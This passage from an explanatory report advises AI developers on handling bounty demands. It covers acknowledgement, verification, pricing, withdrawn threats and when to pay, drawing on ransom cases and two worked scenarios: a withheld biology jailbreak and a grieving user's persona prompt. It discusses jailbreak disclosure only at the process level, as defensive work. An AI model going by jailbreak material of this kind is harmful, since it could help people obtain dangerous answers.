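Danger to other people is a separate matter. Doe states that he sent her friends and colleagues psychological reports about her that he had made with ChatGPT, and later sent threats. In November 2025 she asked OpenAI to ban him. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says he kept his access. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that police later arrested him and that he faced four felony charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A developer should report threats of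 violence to the police whatever the sender's state of mind, and a bounty team that receives worrying emails needs colleagues who can assess them.

Most people attached to a persona are nothing like him. Lopez found psychosis to be the exception even among the users she studied, and a psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing GPT-4o could resemble losing a friend. Staff can't diagnose a stranger from an email and don't need to. They can truthfully tell any claimant what they checked, what they found and that they will not pay. They should run any controlled tests themselves. A professional finder might be glad to run another 40 trials, but a claimant who has hardly slept for a week may stay up all night to do them.

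## Handling a demand step by step

When an email arrives that reports a flaw and asks for money, the developer's staff rarely know whether the sender is a professional, a confused beginner, a criminal or someone severely sleep-deprived. They can start the same way in every case. Under the procedure in the table, staff handle the repair separately from any argument about money, and they wait to judge whether the demand is extortion until they have something to test.

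Most published guidance concerns ordinary software. In the last column, "guidance" marks steps that a security body or experienced practitioners recommend. "Inference" marks steps that follow from the laws and cases already described, or from how AI models work, rather than from published advice.

| Step | What the developer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Sends a reference number and a named contact within one working day | Guidance, but the time limit is inference |
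| Point to the rules | Links to the disclosure policy and the table of rewards | Guidance |
| Ask for detail | Requests the model version, the number of attempts and evidence that staff can test | Guidance, adapted to models by inference |
| Protect users | Starts looking for the flaw and limiting the damage, whatever happens about money | Guidance for reported flaws, inference for withheld ones |
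| Verify | Reproduces the result and checks whether anyone has misused it | Guidance |
| Set the price | Pays what the public table gives, or nothing | Guidance |
| Classify the demand | Applies the five questions about access, conditions, refusal, silence and standing offers | Inference |
| Keep a record | Notes who decided what, when and why | Inference |

### The first reply

*Getting a vulnerability report*, from Papua New Guinea's national response team (PNGCERT), advises companies to acknowledge the finder and explain what they will do next. Doing this requires no technical judgement, so one working day is enough. Pen Test Partners, the firm Eurostar accused of blackmail, tells companies to set up a security address and "MONITOR it".

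CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets an outer limit on waiting for replies to later messages. A company counts as unresponsive after at least two weeks of silence if an agreed publication date has passed, or if six weeks have gone by since it last replied. The finder may then publish.

Practitioners differ on whether the reply should mention money. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, in SC Media's *What to do when a bug bounty request sounds more like extortion*, advises companies to avoid acknowledging the payment request and to treat the message as a normal report. This keeps staff from bargaining on the first day, but a sender who gets no answer about money will probably ask again, less politely. Own Your Online's *Managing incidents*, from the New Zealand government, suggests a better solution. The company's policy should state what it will do if someone wants payment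 before giving details. Staff can then link to the policy, answer in one sentence and move on:

> Thank you for writing. Your reference is 4172 and I am your contact. Our rules and rewards are at this link. We pay the listed reward once we confirm a flaw, and we don't agree on prices beforehand. Which model did you use, how many times did you try, and how often did it work? We are looking into this now, whether or not we pay a reward.

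A request for evidence can settle a case before anyone has to decide whether it is extortion. Coinbase describes a sender who claimed that he had decrypted the data of 306 million users and that someone had offered him 450,000 for the exploit "for wrong reasons". Coinbase thought the remark about the offer bordered on extortion. Its staff asked for evidence they could check, received nothing and closed the case. The sender then wrote that he was talking to two news organisations. Coinbase's investigation found nothing to support the claims.

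### Starting the repair without the details

CERT/CC separates the question of whether there is a flaw to fix from the question of whether the finder did something wrong, which an angry company tends to confuse. A company should fix a real flaw even if the finder broke its rules or reported something outside the program's scope. If the finder stops replying, the company should continue without her.

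A developer can begin work even if the finder has withheld the jailbreak's text, as long as she has named the subject and the model. The developer's testers can look for the jailbreak, specialists can search recent records for answers the model should have refused, and engineers can make the classifier for that subject stricter for a week or two. They should keep the change narrow so that it affects fewer customers with harmless questions. Own Your Online suggests asking another company to investigate if the request for payment makes staff uncomfortable, and outside testers could investigate a jailbreak in the same way.

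If the staff find her text in the company's records, they should pay her the listed reward as if she had sent it, provided she has kept to the rules. No published guidance requires this, but otherwise finders would learn that if they even hint at a flaw, the company can take it without paying.

To verify a jailbreak, staff need to run it enough times on the model version the finder used. To verify a claim about behaviour or persona, they need to run trials with a control. CRA's *“Bug bounty” demands* (2024), from a consulting firm that sells such investigations, adds a check on whether the finder or anyone else has already exploited the flaw. If a second person reports the same flaw, CERT/CC advises checking that the report is independent and, if it is, considering a faster repair and earlier publication, because a flaw two people have found is probably easy to find.

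### Setting the price

Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told SC Media that a company should not pay if its policy doesn't provide for payment, because paying sets a precedent. According to CRA, the US Department of Justice warns that paying bounties without a carefully designed written program raises a company's risk of unintentionally breaking the law.

A developer that has no bounty table can thank the finder, repair the flaw and publish a table for next time. CRA quotes an average bounty of $1,000, with $12,000 at the 90th percentile for high and critical flaws. Those figures come from software bounty programs, so they are only a rough guide to jailbreaks, but staff can compare them with a demand for $50,000.

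Some finders ask for a job instead of a reward. Aravind Swaminathan, a lawyer at Orrick, told SC Media that such requests get complicated because the salary might be a bounty or a payment for silence. A developer can avoid most of the difficulty by closing the report before inviting the finder to apply like anyone else.

### Letting a finder take back a threat

Ellis points out that finders vary in writing skill, command of the language and understanding of what is acceptable. CERT/CC recommends treating a finder's early oversteps as "teachable moments". It has also seen inexperienced companies react badly to a plain question about bounties, so the recipient may be the one at fault.

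Neither gives a method for withdrawing a threat, but a simple one would work. The staff quote the sentence that worries them, explain how it reads, and ask what the finder will do if the company doesn't pay. They give her a few days to answer or to resend her report without the sentence. If she replies that she will do nothing, the case continues and she can still earn the reward. The developer should write this second chance into its policy. Otherwise, if the policy says that any threat forfeits the bounty, staff may have to choose between following it and using common sense.

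The company keeps the original sentence on file. Under English law, the sender may already have committed an offence even if they later withdraw it, but the company doesn't have to report every clumsy email to the police.

Staff also have to avoid making threats of their own. Telling someone "Send us the jailbreak or we will report you" means demanding something valuable while threatening to accuse them of a crime, which is close to what section 875(d) prohibits. If the company thinks it should call the police, it should do so without offering to stay silent in exchange for the jailbreak.

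Swaminathan and Ellis both recommend a trick for dealing with finders who withhold a flaw until they are paid. The company invites the finder into a private bounty program without mentioning that nobody else is in it. The finder then hands over the flaw for fear that a rival will report it first. Both men say this often works, but it depends on misleading someone whose trust the company needs. It also creates bounty paperwork around what may be extortion, which looks bad after the Uber case. An AI developer with a real program can get much the same effect honestly by telling the finder that other people are testing the same model and that only the first valid report earns the reward.

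### When to stop, and whom to call

CERT/CC adds that its advice to be lenient does not mean companies should "acquiesce to aggression or abuse". The talk about money should end if the finder does any of these things:

- She repeats a threat after the staff have asked her to withdraw it.
- She reveals that she holds stolen data or used somebody else's password.
- She twice refuses to provide evidence that staff can test.
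- She raises her price after accepting the company's.
- She asks the company to mislead an official or to misdescribe the payment.

Coinbase's case supports stopping when the evidence never arrives, but the other limits are inferences. *What to Do When You Receive a Bug Bounty Email* reports that OWASP, the security standards body, also warns that demanding payment for not publishing may be extortion. Stopping applies only to money, so the repair continues and the staff tell the finder that she can still send the details without conditions.

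Lawyers should see any message that may contain a threat, but they shouldn't take over the correspondence. CERT/CC says that "lawyers alone are rarely the right answer" and that letters ordering finders to stop tend to backfire. The police get involved when someone keeps up a threat to get money, has stolen data or threatens violence.

The developer has to tell a regulator if the law requires notice, as it does for most thefts of personal data, or if the regulator is already investigating the safeguards involved. It should also tell government testers about a jailbreak that could help someone cause severe harm, and preferably include its own assessment.

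The staff bring in other developers as soon as they have reason to think the flaw affects those developers' models. When many companies are involved, CERT/CC suggests using an outside coordinator and shortening the embargo. If the finder is still withholding the text, the developer can at least tell the others which subject to watch. Large customers who have built products on the model may need a private warning too. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source projects, describes keeping a list of users who learn of a flaw under embargo and recommends publishing within 90 days of the report.

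### What no agreement may conceal

An agreement with a finder can keep a dangerous prompt and the model's answers confidential for as long as they remain dangerous. It should state truthfully what the finder did and what the money is for, which Uber's NDA did not do. It should also leave both sides free to talk to regulators, the police and other affected developers. No such agreement cancels a legal duty to notify people whose data was stolen. Before anyone signs, staff should change any wording they would be unwilling to show a regulator.

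The record matters because officials may ask for it. After the attack on the education company Instructure in May 2026, the US Department of Education (2026) requested the company's incident response plan, evidence of drills and risk assessments. The record of a payment to a finder should include her original messages, the test results, the legal advice, and who approved the sum and why. A record that staff wrote at the time will be more convincing than one they put together after a subpoena.

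### Whether to pay under threat

Some people think a company should never pay someone who threatens it, because paying encourages others to make threats. The FBI strongly discourages paying ransoms for this reason, and also because attackers often return for more. Others allow an exception when lives are at stake. The usual example is a hospital that can't treat patients while its computers are locked. The equivalent for AI would be a withheld jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon capable of killing many people.

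The statistics support refusing to pay, though less strongly than they seem to. TechTarget's *Instructure cyberattack reignites ransom payment debate* cites a CrowdStrike survey in which 93% of victims who paid still had their data stolen, and attackers struck 83% of them again. The article gives no matching figures for victims who refused. Attackers may return to a badly defended company whether or not it paid, and they often copy the data before they ask for money, so paying can't prevent the theft. In another survey, 58% of security chiefs said they would consider paying, which shows that payment is tempting but not whether it works.

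Paying may not end a demand. In 2024, the health company Change Healthcare paid $22 million to a group called ALPHV, which then disappeared. According to ITPro, an affiliate of the group still had the data and demanded money again. A developer could face the same problem after paying a finder who has shared her jailbreak with a friend, even if she keeps her own promise.

On 11 May 2025, Coinbase received an email from people who had bribed its overseas support staff to copy customer data, as Arab News' *Coinbase warns of up to $400 million hit from cyberattack* (2025) reported. The senders wanted $20 million "to cover this up", according to a company blog post that CyberScoop quoted. Coinbase refused and made the theft public four days later. In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), it promised to repay customers whom the thieves had tricked into sending them money and offered the same $20 million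 as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction.

Coinbase would probably have owed much of the breach's expected cost however it responded. Fortune (2025) put that cost at $180 million to $400 million, covering repairs and repayments to customers. Coinbase announced the theft itself, which left the attackers with no secret to sell, and its reward gave anyone who knew them a reason to turn them in. A developer can copy the announcement by telling officials and affected companies about a jailbreak before the finder's deadline. A public bounty on a finder would be absurd in all but the worst cases.

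Instructure's Canvas software holds coursework and grades for thousands of schools. A group called ShinyHunters broke in, set a payment deadline of 6 May 2026, and escalated when Instructure didn't pay, according to CyberScoop. IST's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026) reports that the next day, during final exams, the group put a demand for roughly $10 million on the login pages of about 300 customers. On 11 May, the day before the threatened leak, Instructure announced that it had "reached an agreement".

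The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation* treats this as a ransom payment, which is the natural reading. Instructure never explicitly confirmed it, and Chan (2026), in *Deal reached with hackers to delete data stolen from the Canvas*, reported that the company gave no details. According to Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026), it received the data, logs showing that the hackers had destroyed their copies, and an assurance that they would not extort its customers. Malwarebytes' *Stolen Canvas data was “returned” after hacker agreement, Instructure says* (2026) objected to the word "returned", since a thief can hand back a file and keep a copy. A log of one copy's deletion can't show that no others exist.

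IST's account, published in September, mentions no later leak, so the hackers may have kept their word. But many schools stayed disconnected after the deal because they doubted that Instructure controlled its own systems, and on 15 May the FBI warned schools to expect further extortion attempts. Official questions also continued. A House committee had announced an inquiry hours before the deal, and the Senate HELP Committee later asked about the agreement itself.

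The attempt against Mistral, a French AI developer, involved far less money. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP advertised about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for $25,000 and invited the company to buy them. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that the group would release everything for free if nobody bought them within a week. Mistral confirmed that intruders had got into a code management system, but said they had not reached its core code, user data or research systems. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that, when the advertisement appeared, there was no public evidence that the files were authentic.

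Those reports date from the week of the sale, so they can't show how refusing affected Mistral. The case is still useful because the price, $25,000, was so low that a large company might pay it just to be rid of the problem, without being sure that the files were real or that it was the only buyer. Paying would also show other thieves that the company pays small sums quickly. Paying an anonymous seller is a legal risk as well, since the United States prohibits payments to sanctioned groups and the company can't check whether the seller belongs to one.

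All these companies faced people who had stolen copies of their data. The companies still had the originals, so a payment could buy only silence or deletion. The case for an exception is stronger for a withheld jailbreak, because the developer lacks the text and could use it to protect people. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it could block the jailbreak within days of buying it, and what the finder did with her copy would then matter much less. If people have already downloaded the model, the money would again buy little except silence.

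Paying more to a finder who holds out still teaches others to hold out. Suppose a developer receives 40 qualifying jailbreaks a year and pays $35,000 for each. It then pays one finder $50,000 because she held out, and other finders hear about it. If a quarter of them now do the same, the developer spends an extra $150,000 a year, which it can afford. But if each negotiation lasts two weeks, ten serious jailbreaks a year stay open two weeks longer than necessary. Hiding the payment would slow the spread of this tactic, but it would involve the kind of concealment for which Sullivan was convicted.

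A developer should therefore normally refuse to pay, and should never pay for silence. Paying is defensible only if the developer needs the missing details to prevent mass harm, a specialist has seen enough of the model's answers to confirm the danger, and restricting the model's answers on that subject would not protect people well enough. That last condition is hard to meet because a developer, unlike a hospital, can usually switch off part of its own service. If it is met, the police and government testers should take part in the decision, and the developer should record the money as a payment made under threat. These conditions are inferences, and no developer is known to have tested them.

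### A withheld jailbreak, from first email to close

Suppose the woman with the jailbreak is a professional tester, and the company runs a bounty program with a top reward of $35,000. On Monday she writes that she has a universal jailbreak on biology. She asks for $50,000 and says she will send the details once the company agrees.

The company replies that afternoon with the letter above. A manager opens a file, testers start looking for the jailbreak, and engineers make the biology classifier slightly stricter, so it refuses some students' homework questions.

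On Tuesday she answers that she doesn't trust the company to pay once it has seen her text, and that other people are interested. Her contact asks whether she means that she will give them the text if the company declines. On Wednesday she replies that she doesn't mean that, explains that the remark was a sales line and that she has no other buyer, and takes it back. The contact thanks her and puts both messages in the file.

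Her distrust is reasonable, because the company could cheat her. The company offers her a test on a temporary account, using ten questions it chooses, and warns her that it can read everything she types there. It also promises in writing that if the test reveals a jailbreak that meets its rules, it will owe her the listed reward as though she had submitted the jailbreak. This promise gives her a claim of right before she discloses anything.

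She runs the test on Thursday, and a specialist judges eight of the ten answers dangerous. Under the company's rubric, that result earns $28,000. She objects that the specialist graded two answers too low, and an outside expert agrees with her about one of them. This raises the reward to $30,000, which the company pays.

The jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, so on Friday the company tells that developer and the government's testers. The repair takes three weeks because the first version doesn't stop reworded prompts. Under the agreement, the jailbreak's text and the dangerous answers stay confidential while they could still help an attacker. Ninety days after her report, she may publish that she found a severe jailbreak, when she reported it and how long the repair took.

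If she had replied on Wednesday that she would sell to criminals unless the company matched their price, her contact would have asked her once to withdraw the threat. If she had refused, the company would have stopped discussing money, called its lawyers and the police, warned government testers and kept the stricter classifier in place. She could still have sent the text without conditions, but she would have lost the reward.

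### A persona and a newspaper

The lighthouse keeper's friend has already asked for $20,000 in exchange for the prompt she believes revives him. Now she writes again: "Pay me by Friday or I will tell the newspapers that you killed him."

Her email has a price, a deadline and a harm that follows refusal, so on paper it resembles the clearest case of extortion in the earlier table. It gives her almost no leverage, though. Everyone knows that the company retired the model, and a newspaper could have written about it at any time. The company answers the same day:

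> I'm sorry that losing him has been so hard. You are free to talk to journalists. We won't pay you not to, or treat you any differently if you do. We don't offer rewards for prompts like yours. If you think we owe you a refund or misused your chats, the two colleagues copied here can look into it. If the line about Friday came out more harshly than you meant, you can tell me and we'll leave it there.

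This deals with the threat without accusing her of a crime, and it keeps her possible claims open. Meanwhile, the staff run her prompt and a plain request 20 times each and find no clear difference. They also check whether the keeper gives dangerous advice, which would be worth fixing whoever reported it, and find only complaints about the gulls. The billing team finds that the company charged her for a month after the model was no longer available, and refunds $20.

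On Thursday she sends three emails before dawn, saying she didn't mean to threaten anyone and can't sleep. A colleague with training in such cases takes over, explains the results in plain words and shows her how to download her old chats. He tells her she doesn't need to run any more tests and gives her a helpline number. Nobody asks her to sign an NDA, so she can discuss all of it with her friends or a doctor. If she had threatened an employee, the colleague would have called the police that morning.

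A journalist calls on Friday anyway. The press office confirms that the company retired the model and doesn't buy persona prompts, but declines to discuss any individual user. A short article appears on Saturday. The manager notes in the file that the sender withdrew her threat, adds the test results and the names of the people who handled the case, and closes it with the $20 refund as the only payment.
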